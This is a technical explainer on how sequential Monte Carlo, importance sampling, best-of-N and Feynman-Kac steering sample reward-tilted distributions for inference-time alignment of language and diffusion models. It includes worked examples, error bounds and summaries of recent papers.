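# How well particle methods sample reward-tilted distributions in inference-time alignment

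## What is a reward-tilted distribution, and how do particles sample from it?

Inference-time alignment steers a trained generative model while it produces an output, without changing the model's parameters. The model may be a language model, which generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, or a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image, a protein structure or a passage of text remains. Without steering, the model produces each possible output x with probability p(x). The term "base model" refers to both the unsteered model and this distribution. A reward function r(x) assigns a number to each output, such as a score from a model trained on human preferences or the result of checking a mathematical answer. Steering makes high-reward outputs more likely.

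The usual target for steering has an exact form, the reward-tilted distribution:

p_β(x) = p(x) exp(β r(x)) / Z

The tilt strength β ≥ 0 sets how much reward counts relative to staying close to the base model. The normalising constant Z is the sum of p(x) exp(β r(x)) over all possible outputs x, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) draws samples from the tilted distribution by extending several partial outputs, called particles, in parallel. At intervals, it copies the promising particles and drops others.

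### Where the target comes from

The formula solves an optimisation problem. Let q be any distribution over outputs that a steered model might have. Its average reward is E_q[r], and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far it has moved from the base model:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )

For outputs drawn from q, this is the average logarithm of how many times more probable q makes them than p does. It is zero when the two distributions agree, positive otherwise, and infinite if q ever produces something to which p gives no probability at all. The problem is to find the q that maximises

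E_q[r] − (1/β) KL(q‖p)

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used way to fine-tune language models on people's preferences, commonly has this same objective. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains the purpose of the second term. Without it, the best q puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward, even if the reward function captures human preferences perfectly.

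The solution takes two lines of algebra, which Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, sets out. Putting the formula for p_β into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(q‖p_β) = KL(q‖p) − β E_q[r] + log Z

and, after dividing by β and rearranging,

E_q[r] − (1/β) KL(q‖p) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(q‖p_β)

The left side is the objective. On the right, log Z does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective reaches its maximum exactly when q equals p_β. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) contains the same result for whole trajectories of AI agents. In that paper and in Korbak and colleagues' paper, β is the coefficient of the KL term, which is 1/β in the formulas above.

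One extra unit of reward multiplies an output's odds against any other output by exp(β). Adding a constant to every reward leaves the distribution unchanged. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the range of the rewards. At β = 0, the target is the base model. As β goes to infinity, all probability moves to the output with the highest reward. If several outputs tie, the probability is split among them in proportion to their base-model probabilities.

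Korbak and colleagues value this view mainly because it separates choosing a target distribution from sampling it. A steered model can go wrong because the reward is a poor stand-in for what people want, or because the sampler fails to sample accurately from a good target. A better reward function will not fix the second problem.

### An example with four outcomes

Suppose a model writes two-letter answers using only the letters a and b. The best answer, ab, is rare, and most answers that start with a are aa, the worst answer.

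| Answer | Base probability | Reward | Target, β = 1 | Target, β = 3 | Target, β → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.50 | 0 | 0.146 | 0.001 | 0 |
| ba | 0.30 | 1 | 0.238 | 0.013 | 0 |
| bb | 0.15 | 2 | 0.323 | 0.128 | 0 |
| ab | 0.05 | 3 | 0.293 | 0.858 | 1 |

At β = 1 the products p(x) exp(r(x)) are 0.500, 0.815, 1.108 and 1.004. They sum to Z = 3.428, and dividing each by Z gives the target probabilities. This tilted distribution scores log Z, or 1.232, on the objective, which is the highest possible score. The unchanged base model scores 0.75, its average reward, because it has no KL penalty. A model that always answers ab gets a reward of 3 but has a KL penalty of log 20, or 2.996, so it scores 0.004.

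Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Here the event "aa or ba" has probability 0.80 under the base model and 0.38 under the target at β = 1. No other event has a larger difference, so the distance is 0.42. At β = 3, the distance is 0.81.

### Weights, resampling and best-of-N

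With four outcomes, one can compute Z and sample from the table. For a real model, computing Z would mean summing over every possible text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. Importance sampling avoids this sum. It draws N outputs from the base model, gives each a weight of exp(β r(x)), and divides the weights by their total, so Z cancels. It then picks one output with probability equal to its normalised weight.

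Suppose four draws from the example are aa, aa, ba and bb. At β = 1, their normalised weights are 0.08, 0.08, 0.22 and 0.61. The effective sample size (ESS) measures how evenly the weight is spread. It equals one over the sum of the squared normalised weights, and ranges from 1, when one particle has all the weight, to N, when all N particles have equal weight. These four draws have an ESS of 2.3 at β = 1 and 1.1 at β = 3. The ESS is calculated only from the outputs in a run, which limits what we can learn from it.

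Resampling turns a weighted population into an unweighted one. The simplest form, multinomial resampling, makes N independent draws with replacement from the current particles, choosing each particle with probability equal to its normalised weight. In the example at β = 1, bb receives 2.4 copies on average, and in 14% of cases all four draws land on it. Resampling only copies existing particles, so the answer ab, which was not among the four original particles, cannot appear afterwards.

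Best-of-N, the common alternative, draws N complete outputs independently and keeps the one with the highest reward. On the same N draws, it gives the result that importance sampling would give with β at infinity. Increasing N pushes best-of-N towards the single top answer, whereas it brings importance sampling closer to the target at the user's chosen β. In the example, best-of-4 returns the top answer, ab, 19% of the time, and best-of-100 returns it more than 99% of the time.

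The output law of any such method is the distribution of one output taken from each of many independent runs. The total variation (TV) distance between the output law and the target is a natural measure of sampling error. For best-of-4 and the target at β = 1, this distance is 0.19.

### Sequential Monte Carlo, step by step

Importance sampling uses most of its compute on outputs that turn out to be poor, because it weights them only once they are complete. If the base model rarely produces a high reward, a few samples get nearly all the weight. SMC instead computes weights during generation.

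Statisticians devised the method to estimate a hidden, changing state from noisy observations as they come in. Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön (2019), in *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo*, trace it to the "particle filters" that Stewart and McCarty, Gordon and colleagues, and Kitagawa published in 1992 and 1993. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied it to language models that had to obey constraints such as a limit on word length. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, trained functions to score a partial text by the final reward it is likely to lead to. For diffusion models, Wu, Trippe and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models*, built a sampler for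 outputs with a required property, such as proteins that contain a given fragment. This is also a reward tilt, with β = 1 and the log-probability of the property as the reward. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, extended the approach to arbitrary rewards and called it Feynman-Kac steering.

The versions differ in detail but share one loop. It needs a function V̂ that scores partial outputs, and it runs as follows.

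1. Extend: the base model continues each of the N particles by one step, which may be a token, a block of tokens or a denoising step.
2. Weight: each particle receives the weight V̂(new partial output) / V̂(old partial output). At the last step exp(β r(x)) takes the place of the numerator.
3. Resample: N draws with replacement, made according to weight, replace the population. Heavy particles multiply and light ones vanish.
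4. Repeat these steps until the outputs are complete.
5. Output: after the last weighting, draw one particle according to weight.

Multiplied along the history of one finished output, the weights in the second step reduce to exp(β r(x)) times a constant that all particles share. Every intermediate V̂ cancels because it appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The intermediate scores therefore influence which partial outputs survive, but they don't change the final target. Singhal and colleagues require only that the product of their intermediate factors over a whole run equal the exponential tilt. One of their choices rewards a rise in the score since the last check. Another rewards the highest score so far and applies a correction at the end.

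Implementations vary the loop in several ways. The proposal, which is the distribution that extends the particles, need not be the base model. It can already lean towards high reward, in which case the weight is multiplied by the base model's probability for the step divided by the proposal's, to correct for the difference. Many samplers resample only when the ESS falls below a threshold. Singhal and colleagues instead resample at five fixed points in 100 denoising steps in their image experiments. Some users also return the particle with the highest reward instead of making the final draw. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, do this for mathematics problems, where one correct answer is enough. This amounts to best-of-N on the surviving particles, so the result is no longer a draw from the target, even in principle.

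### The value function

The ideal choice for V̂ is the value function V, which for a partial output is the average of exp(β r(x)) over the base model's possible completions. Zhao and colleagues call it the optimal twist function. Real systems use estimates of V, often from a process reward model, which is a network trained to score partial outputs. Errors in these estimates also affect the sampling.

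In the four-answer example at β = 1, the base model completes the letter a as aa with probability 0.909 and as ab with probability 0.091, so V(a) = 0.909 × 1 + 0.091 × 20.09 = 2.735. The same calculation for the letter b gives V(b) = 4.275. The average of V(a) and V(b), weighted by the first-letter probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, is 3.428, which equals Z.

V is the average of the exponentiated rewards, which is easy to confuse with the exponential of the average reward. The mean reward is 0.27 after a and 1.33 after b. Exponentiating these means makes b seem 2.9 times as promising as a, but the true ratio of values is 1.6. This shortcut underrates a because a small chance of a very high reward adds a lot to V but little to the mean. Lu notes that V and the exponentiated mean agree only to first order in β, so the shortcut is safe only for weak tilts.

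If we knew V, one particle would be enough. At each step, the sampler would multiply the base model's probability for every possible continuation by V(new)/V(old) and sample from the result. These products sum to 1 because V(old) is by definition the base model's average of V(new). Over a complete output, the ratios cancel as before, leaving the target probability, p(x) exp(β r(x))/Z. In the example, the sampler writes a first with probability 0.55 × 2.735/3.428 = 0.439. It then writes b with probability 0.091 × 20.09/2.735 = 0.668, compared with 0.091 under the base model. The product is 0.293, the target probability of ab. Wu and colleagues give the same argument for diffusion models.

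V is hard to compute because it requires an average over every possible future. Lew and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong when a method ignores the future. They asked a model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters, and enforced the rule by blocking each token that would break it. The model generated "mortg", the start of "mortgage", and then had no allowed way to finish the word. A sampler with the correct values of V would have made that start less likely, because few acceptable texts continue from it.

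Even with exact values, the standard loop is not exact. The one-particle sampler uses V to choose each step, whereas the standard loop samples each step from the base model and applies V afterwards as a weight. Two particles that both begin with a may finish as aa and ab, with weights of 0.37 and 7.34, and resampling has to even out the difference by random selection. Golowich and colleagues prove that this form of SMC can need more particles as the output gets longer, even when every value is correct.

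### The guarantee and the usual budget

A limit theorem justifies the method. As N grows, the weighted particles approximate the target arbitrarily closely. Singhal and colleagues take this result from the general theory, where it holds for any intermediate factors with the right product. Wu and colleagues prove it for their own sampler under regularity conditions, and their proof does not require the estimated values to be accurate. A poor V̂ increases the number of particles needed but does not change the limit.

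Zhao and colleagues show that multiplying together the average weight from each step gives an unbiased estimate of Z for any N, any proposal and any intermediate scores. This assumes that V̂ is 1 for the empty output, so that the first weight is the score of the first partial output. With any other starting value, the product has to be multiplied by that value. Averages that use normalised weights, and the output drawn from those weights, do not have this property at finite N and become exact only as N goes to infinity.

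Each particle takes about as much compute as one more complete output, so practitioners often use only 4 to 64. *Rollout Roulette* (2025) applies particle filtering to small language models for mathematics, and its headline results use 4 and 32 particles. Golowich and colleagues vary N from 2 to 128 and use 32 in most of their experiments. Singhal and colleagues steer images with four particles at β = 10, using a preference score that runs from −2 to 2. At that setting, a half-point lead at a single check multiplies a particle's weight by exp(5), or about 148.

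## What does a run with only a few particles return?

The limit theorem does not cover runs with only a few particles. In these runs, the output law can miss the target, and the particles inside one run can end up nearly identical. Papers often use one word, such as "collapse" or "diversity", for both problems, but a sampler can have one without the other.

### The output law and the variety within a run

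If a sampler drew one output exactly from the target and returned N copies of it, its output law would match the target exactly, but the particles in each run would all be identical. A sampler that returns N independent draws from the base model gives particles that vary as much as the base model allows, but in the four-answer example its output law is 0.42 away from the target at β = 1.

The one-particle sampler with exact values is a less artificial example of a sampler whose output follows the correct distribution but has no variety within a run. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) treats it as SMC with N = 1 and the best possible proposal. When the values are only approximate, the paper's bound on the TV distance over T steps is nontrivial only while their error stays below 1/(2T).

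Which property matters depends on the use. A service that sends one reply to each of many users needs the right output law. A designer who asks for four images of the same scene also needs variety. The same goes for anyone who estimates an average from a single run. Suppose a target output has some property with probability s, and each particle on its own follows the target. The share of the N particles with that property is then right on average, but its variance is

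s(1 − s) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

where ρ is the correlation between two particles of the same run. At ρ = 0 the particles are worth N independent samples. At ρ = 1 they are worth one.

Golowich and colleagues' theorems concern only the output law, comparing the target with the final weighted population averaged over all possible runs. They mention loss of variety only in a footnote, noting that it could leave a final best-of-N step with less to choose from. This loss can be severe in small runs. In image steering with two particles, *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) found that both final particles shared an initial ancestor for 87% of prompts.

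In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured the reward and variety of outputs from LLaDA, a diffusion language model with eight billion parameters. They asked it for a three-sentence story whose sentences begin with A, B and C, and gave a third of a point for each correct initial. At β = 10, they varied the number of particles and the ESS threshold for resampling, with five runs per setting. They measured variety by counting distinct four-token sequences in the outputs. Higher thresholds, which mean more frequent resampling, led to higher rewards and less variety.

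For the output law, they compared SMC's rewards with those from rejection sampling, which proposes candidates at each step until it accepts one and so needs no population of particles. Their own sampler came closer to rejection sampling than SMC did at every setting. However, the comparison partly mixes the output law with variety, because it pools all the particles from only five runs. If SMC's output law were exact but every run ended in N copies of one story, five runs would amount to five samples. Under rejection sampling 83% of the stories were perfect, and an estimate of that share from five samples is off by 13 percentage points on average. Some of SMC's measured error may therefore come from a lack of variety. Also, SMC with many particles approaches the rejection-sampling distribution only if the learned values are exact.

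### How far N draws can move the output

With a single weighting step, SMC reduces to importance sampling. The result can be x only if at least one of the N draws from the base model was x, and the probability of that is at most N p(x). The output law q therefore obeys

q(x) ≤ N p(x)

for every output x. The logarithm of q(x)/p(x) never exceeds log N, so its average under q, which is KL(q‖p), cannot exceed log N either. The argument does not involve the reward, β or the weights. It holds for every rule that picks one of N base-model draws, including best-of-N.

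For best-of-N, the KL bound can be tightened to log N − (N − 1)/N. Many papers had used this expression as the exact divergence before *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. In the paper's example of two equally likely outcomes with different rewards, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

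A second two-outcome example shows how restrictive the ceiling is. Suppose the base model's output has reward 1 with probability 0.01 and reward 0 otherwise, and β = 5. The weight of a reward-1 output is exp(5), or 148.4, so Z = 0.99 + 1.484 = 2.474 and the target gives reward 1 a probability of 1.484/2.474 = 0.60. That is 60 times the base probability, but four draws can multiply the base probability by at most four.

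| N | Probability of reward 1, one-step weighting | Probability of reward 1, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 16 | 0.135 | 0.149 |
| 64 | 0.351 | 0.474 |
| 256 | 0.534 | 0.924 |
| 1,024 | 0.585 | 1.000 |
| Target | 0.600 | 0.600 |

With two outcomes, the TV distance to the target is the difference between the table's probability of a reward-1 output and 0.60. At N = 4 it is 0.56 for both methods. Both pick a reward-1 output almost every time they have one, but 96% of runs have none among their four particles. Although the selection is greedy, the output distribution stays within 0.03 of the base model, and its average reward is a fifteenth of the target's.

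The KL divergence is a poor guide to how many draws are enough. The target's divergence from the base model is only 2.09, which log N exceeds once N reaches 9. But the chance of seeing at least one reward-1 output in N draws is 1 − 0.99^N, which does not reach the target's 0.60 until N = 92. With fewer draws, no selection rule can match the target.

Best-of-N reaches the target at about that point and then overshoots it. Best-of-91 gives a probability of 0.599, which is almost exactly right, but only by coincidence, since the method doesn't use β. A test at N = 91 alone would make best-of-N look like a faithful sampler.

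### Soft best-of-n

In work on language models, one-step weighting goes by the name of soft best-of-n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) contains an exact formula for its output law:

q(x) = p(x) exp(β r(x)) × E[1/A(x)]

Here A(x) is the average weight in a run that contains x and N − 1 other draws from the base model, and E averages over those other draws. The target has 1/Z in place of E[1/A(x)]. A finite run thus estimates Z by the average weight of its own draws, including x.

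A(x) increases with the reward of x, so q(x)/p_β(x) falls as the reward rises. One-step weighting therefore never has a higher average reward than the target, whatever N and β are. The ratio q(x)/p(x) rises with the reward, so even with too few draws the average never falls below the base model's.

The proofs of Golowich and colleagues show why the returned outputs have less reward on average than the target distribution. Each run's average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z, and weighting each run's output by that estimate would recover the target exactly. A user who takes one output from each run counts them all equally. In the two-outcome example with N = 4, the estimate of Z is 1 for a run without a reward-1 output and 37.9 for a run with one, so the second run should count about 38 times as much. Golowich and colleagues prove that the TV distance from the target is at most half the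 average relative error of the estimate of Z. In the example, this bound is 0.57 and the actual distance is 0.56.

How fast the error shrinks depends on how unevenly the base model spreads the weights. Let CV be the standard deviation of exp(β r) under the base model divided by its mean. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that

KL(p_β‖q) ≤ log(1 + CV²/N)

In the example, CV² is 35, so the bound is 2.28 at N = 4 and 0.13 at N = 256. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, any β ≤ log(1 + 4Nε) keeps this divergence below ε. For ε = 0.1, this condition allows β up to about 1 with four draws and 3.3 with 64.

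The paper also shows that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall in average reward relative to the target is at most M/(M + N), where M = exp(β)/Z − 1. In the example, M is 59, so the bound at N = 4 is 94%, and the actual shortfall is also 94%.

The paper's theorem that the TV distance for soft best-of-n can shrink no faster than 1/√N is incorrect. Under that bound, quadrupling N would at best halve the distance, but in the two-outcome example the distance drops by a factor of more than four, from 0.066 at N = 256 to 0.015 at N = 1,024. The standard expansion for ratios of averages also gives an error of order 1/N when N is large.

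Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as β goes to zero, the method picks each of the N draws with equal probability and so reproduces the base model. (Their λ is the β used here, but in the earlier soft best-of-n paper λ is 1/β.) How large β must be before the method turns into best-of-N depends on N. At β = 5, the two columns of the table agree for 4 draws but differ widely for 256.

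### Resampling more than once

Resampling during generation raises the ceiling. Let h be the number of selections in a run, counting each resampling and the final draw, and follow one particular output x. After the first extension, the expected number of particles that match the beginning of x is N times the base probability of that beginning. Resampling can at best fill all N places with copies of a matching particle, so it multiplies the expected number by N at most. The base model then extends the copies, and each goes on matching x with its usual probability. Repeating this up to the final draw gives

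q(x) ≤ N^h p(x)

and hence KL(q‖p) ≤ h log N. Four particles and five selections allow a factor of 1,024 where a single selection allows 4. The bound assumes that the base model is the proposal. With another proposal, that proposal's distribution takes the place of p, which is how the one-particle sampler can reach the target.

A run often cannot reach the ceiling. In a two-step version of the two-outcome example, each step goes well with probability 0.1, and the reward is 1 only if both do. The base and target probabilities are still 0.01 and 0.60. With four particles, exact values as guidance and one resampling between the steps, a run returns a reward-1 output with probability 0.098. That is two and a half times the 0.039 of one-step weighting, but below the ceiling of 0.16 and far below the target.

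The advantage of selecting symbol by symbol over selecting among whole sequences grows with length. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* analyses sequences of m independent symbols whose reward is the average over the symbols. The number of whole sequences that best-of-n must draw to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows exponentially with m, because nearly all long sequences score close to the mean. Choosing the best of n candidates for each symbol avoids this. If half of all candidates are good, choosing from four gives a good symbol 94% of the time, whatever the sequence length. Real text has no separate reward for each symbol, so a sampler has to rely on intermediate scores.

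Intermediate resampling also removes the guarantee that the average reward stays at or below the target's. In the four-answer example at β = 1, the target's average reward is 1.76. Suppose the scores for the first letter favour *a* so strongly that no particle starting with *b* survives. With enough particles left for an accurate final draw, the output's average reward would be 2.00.

### The greedy limit

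*Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) proves that, for a fixed pool of candidates with a single highest reward, the probability that resampling keeps only copies of the top candidate tends to one as β grows. The proof covers multinomial resampling and two common schemes with less random variation. Moderate settings can come close to this limit. With four particles at β = 10, a particle whose reward is half a point above that of three equal others has 98% of the weight and takes all four places 92% of the time.

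The base model then extends N copies of one partial output, and the next resampling keeps the best continuation. This is a greedy search on the intermediate scores, known as blockwise best-of-N. Beirami and colleagues show that its KL divergence from the base model is at most the average number of blocks times (log N − (N − 1)/N). *CoDe* (2025) gives the same bound for diffusion models. With N = 4 and 100 denoising steps, the bound is 3.2 when selecting every 20 steps and 64 when selecting at every step.

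A greedy search can move far from the base model without gaining much reward, even when its scores are exact. The four-answer example shows this with four particles and the exact value function, in the limit as β goes to infinity. The best answer is ab, so the value function is higher for the first letter a, however unlikely b is to follow it. At least one particle starts with a in 96% of runs, and resampling then makes all four start with a. The base model follows a with b only 9% of the time, so the four continuations include ab in just 32% of those runs. In the rest, the output is aa, the worst answer. Overall, the sampler returns aa 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the base model. Its average reward is 0.99, compared with 1.71 for best-of-4 and 3 for the target.

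Scores based on the average reward after each letter would favour b instead. The same greedy search would then get an average reward of 1.72 but return ab in only 3% of runs.

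## What happens when partial outputs are scored wrongly?

Rewards apply to finished outputs. A preference model cannot score an image that is still mostly noise, and an answer checker cannot score a solution that has not reached an answer. SMC resamples long before outputs are finished, so it relies on an estimate V̂ of the value function. Some errors in V̂ only waste particles, while others change the distribution that the sampler approaches as N grows.

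### How samplers estimate the value

At every denoising step, a diffusion model predicts the average clean output that the current noisy state could lead to. The score that takes the least compute is the reward of this prediction. But an average of several possible outputs need not resemble any of them. For images, it is a blurred picture. Suppose a noisy state leads to −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the reward is x². Both outputs have a reward of 1, so the true value is exp(β). The predicted average is 0, which has a reward of 0, so the estimated value is exp(0) = 1.

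A rollout avoids the blur by finishing the output and scoring the result. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) does this by continuing the denoising from 51 evenly spaced points in the run. If the step size is unchanged, those continuations add up to about 25 complete generations per particle. A single random rollout gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of V. In the four-answer example at β = 1, the true value from the letter a is 2.735, but ten out of eleven rollouts end in aa and give an estimate of 1, while the eleventh gives 20.09.

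Learning a value function moves this computation into training. Singhal and colleagues describe a network that takes a noisy version of a data sample and predicts exp(r) for the clean one. The best prediction under squared error is the mean of exp(r) given the noisy sample, so a perfect network would return the value function for β = 1, provided that the base model matches the data.

For mathematics, the usual choice is a process reward model that estimates the probability s that a partial solution will end in a correct answer. If a correct answer has reward 1 and a wrong one 0, an accurate s gives the value exactly:

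V = 1 + s (exp(β) − 1)

Singhal and colleagues also propose sampling several endings and averaging exp(r), but they apply β afterwards, by raising the average to the power β. The result equals V only at β = 1, and sampling more endings does not correct the error at other values. In the four-answer example at β = 3, the true values favour the letter a over b by a factor of 5.0, but the powers of the exact averages favour b over a by a factor of 3.8.

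### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

The standard loop weights particles by ratios of scores, so the intermediate scores cancel by the end of a run. A bad score still changes which particles survive along the way. If V̂ scores the letter "a" ten times too high in the four-answer example at β = 1, then with very many particles, 89% of those that survive the first resampling begin with "a", although the target gives such answers only 44%. The last weights divide by the inflated score, so the final draw has exactly the target probabilities.

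With four particles, all four survivors begin with a in 58% of runs, compared with 16% when the scores are exact. When this happens, the final weights cannot correct for the wrong scores, because no answer that begins with b is left to reweight.

The scores cancel only if the sampler stores each one and later divides by that same number, because a fresh random estimate would not cancel the old one. The score must also be positive wherever a good ending is possible, since a particle with zero weight is permanently lost.

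If a sampler multiplies the scores themselves instead of their ratios, nothing cancels. The limit for many particles becomes

p(x) × V̂₁ × V̂₂ × … × exp(β r(x))

divided by its own normalising constant. Accurate scores do not help. In the four-answer example, multiplying by the exact value of the first letter raises the share of answers beginning with b from 0.56 to 0.67, so the TV distance from the target is 0.11 even with infinitely many particles. Errors also compound: a score that overrates one kind of beginning by 20% at each of ten checks multiplies its odds by six.

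### Three potentials for Feynman-Kac steering

Singhal and colleagues call their weighting factors potentials and require their product over a run to equal exp(β r(x)). *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) applies the same condition to flow matching, a relative of diffusion, and notes that the choice of potential affects how fast the sampler converges. Here, r̂ denotes the estimated reward of a partial output.

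| Potential | Factor at an intermediate check | Final factor |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | exp(β × (current r̂ − previous r̂)) | exp(β × (r(x) − previous r̂)) |
| Max | exp(β × highest r̂ so far) | exp(β r(x)) divided by all earlier factors |
| Sum | exp(β × total of r̂ so far) | exp(β r(x)) divided by all earlier factors |

The factors of the difference potential telescope, but the starting state's score does not cancel. Singhal and colleagues give every starting state a factor of 1, so the product is exp(β r(x)) divided by exp(β r̂), where r̂ is the starting state's score. The divisor has no effect if all particles start with the same score, as they can in a text model that begins with every token hidden. Image particles start from different noise, so the divisor is harmless only if their first predictions all earn about the same reward.

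The max and sum potentials meet the condition because their last factor cancels the earlier ones. This correction can be large. For example, if two particles finish with equal rewards at β = 10, but one had a running maximum 0.1 higher at each of four checks, the max potential raises that particle's relative weight by a factor of exp(4), or about 55, and then lowers it by the same factor at the end. In a run of four particles, resampling has probably removed the other particle by then.

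Leaving out the correction changes the target distribution. If every intermediate score r̂ equalled the final reward, five uncorrected checks at β = 10 would act like a single tilt of β = 50 under the max potential and β = 150 under the sum potential. *Controllable protein design with particle-based Feynman-Kac steering* (2025) accordingly treats the difference potential as exact and the max and sum potentials as heuristics.

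Singhal and colleagues nevertheless found that the max potential gave the best match between images and prompts on every model they tried. They point out that the difference potential gives a low weight to a particle that reaches the top reward early, because its reward can't rise any further. They also saw less variety among particles with the max potential. Prompt matching measures quality, so we can't tell from this result which potential sampled the target best.

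### Three ways of looking ahead on a ring

*Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps* (Sabour, Albergo and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of the score in two dimensions, where rejection sampling can draw from the true target. The base model generates points on a ring. The reward is high where the ring meets a zigzag pattern and nearly flat away from the data, which imitates large vision-language models used as judges.

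The experiment compared three intermediate scores. The first is the reward of the noisy point itself. The second is the reward of the denoiser's average prediction. The third uses a flow map, a network that jumps from a noisy point to the end of the model's deterministic denoising path. All three scores grow in proportion to time, from zero at the start to the full reward at the end. Each run had 10,000 particles and resampled whenever the effective sample size (ESS) fell below 90% of that number.

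The table gives two distances from the true target. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of many smooth functions under the two distributions, and the sliced Wasserstein distance compares their projections onto lines.

| Steps | Look-ahead | Mean reward | MMD | Sliced Wasserstein | Resamplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 0.911 | 0.996 | 0.578 | 46 |
| 50 | Denoiser | 0.917 | 3.973 | 0.988 | 47 |
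| 50 | Flow map | 0.621 | 0.043 | 0.060 | 5 |
| 100 | None | 0.958 | 0.460 | 0.443 | 64 |
| 100 | Denoiser | 0.949 | 4.131 | 0.979 | 81 |
| 100 | Flow map | 0.925 | 0.065 | 0.083 | 10 |
| 200 | None | 0.977 | 4.332 | 0.902 | 84 |
| 200 | Denoiser | 0.964 | 3.016 | 0.942 | 135 |
| 200 | Flow map | 0.967 | 0.065 | 0.126 | 9 |
| 500 | None | 0.972 | 3.459 | 0.857 | 155 |
| 500 | Denoiser | 0.976 | 3.717 | 0.977 | 198 |
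| 500 | Flow map | 0.971 | 0.031 | 0.089 | 6 |

At 500 steps the three mean rewards are almost identical, but the samples without look-ahead and those with the denoiser have collapsed into small blobs that miss most of the zigzag. Someone who looked only at the reward would rate all three samplers equally good at 500 steps and would choose the wrong one at 50.

Sabour and colleagues prove that their weights correct for any intermediate score that starts at zero and ends at the true reward. With enough particles and small enough steps, all three versions would reach the same target, so the blobs result from inefficient sampling. Even 10,000 particles were too few in two dimensions, which suggests that four may be too few for image steering. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the weights, because the gradient of the score also moves the particles, so a poor look-ahead damages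 both the proposal and the weighting.

They also prove that the flow map gives the steadiest weights of any linear look-ahead when the data are Gaussian and the reward is linear. By their formula, the size of the advantage depends on how spread out the data are. If the data are as spread out as the starting noise, the accumulated variance of the log-weights is about 20% higher with the denoiser or with no look-ahead than with the flow map. If the data are a tenth as wide, it is about 3 times as high with the denoiser and 23 times as high with no look-ahead.

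The flow map does not always give the steadiest weights. On images of handwritten digits, with 128 particles and a mild tilt towards zeros, it did so under the default dynamics, but under three alternative dynamics its weights were the least steady and the denoiser's were the steadiest. Two of these alternatives require the value function, which averages over random endings, whereas a flow map supplies a single ending.

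Better look-ahead also helped Feynman-Kac steering on a text-to-image benchmark. With 64 particles, replacing the denoiser's prediction with a flow map raised the score from 66.1 to 68.8. Best-of-64 with the same base model reached 70.9 at about the same compute.

### Completions that could never occur

Masked diffusion models for text or proteins start with every token hidden and reveal a few at a time. In one pass, the network predicts each hidden token separately, so filling in all of them at once ignores how they depend on one another. Suppose two neighbouring positions must read xy or yx, with equal probability. Independent choices produce an invalid xx or yy half the time. With twenty such pairs, all filled in at once, about one completion in a million is valid.

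Christie, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Intermediate Rewards for SMC-based Guidance in Masked Discrete Diffusion*, tested how wrongly scored partial outputs affect steering. They used artificial sequence-design problems, resembling biological ones, in which certain tokens may never follow certain others. This structure let them compute every probability exactly, so network error could not affect the comparison. They steered 128-token sequences with 16 particles at six tilt strengths, running each setting 100 times on each of ten problems.

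When invalid sequences carried no information about the reward, steering with scores from independent completions did no better than best-of-16, and sometimes did worse. Neither giving invalid completions a reward of zero nor averaging over only the valid ones helped. Giving them a reward of minus infinity is riskier, because a particle whose sampled completions are all invalid gets a weight of zero and is dropped, even if it could have finished well.

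Scores from completions that respected the dependencies restored the guidance. So did scores from independent completions when the reward gave invalid sequences partial credit for containing the right patterns. Christie and colleagues suspect that many published successes relied on this kind of partial credit. When the aim is toxic text, for example, one swear word may show that a garbled completion is heading toward it. They measured the best reward among the final particles, which shows whether the scores guided the search but not whether the samples matched the target distribution.

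With a real network, generating completions that respect the dependencies takes many passes. Christie and colleagues suggest not scoring heavily masked sequences. One could instead hide part of a finished sequence and fill it in again, which leaves few tokens to predict.

### Drawing many endings in one step

*Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the computation that rollouts require in continuous diffusion models. An ordinary flow map returns only one of the clean outputs that a noisy state could lead to. Suppose a state leads to −1 or +1 with equal probability, the reward is x, and the state's value is the expected value of exp(βx). At β = 1, a flow map that returns +1 gives a value of 2.72, while the true value is 1.54.

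A Meta Flow Map takes fresh noise as a second input. Each draw gives another possible ending in a single step, so the sampler can average exp(β r) over many endings without simulating any of them in full. Training does not involve the reward, so the same map works for any new reward.

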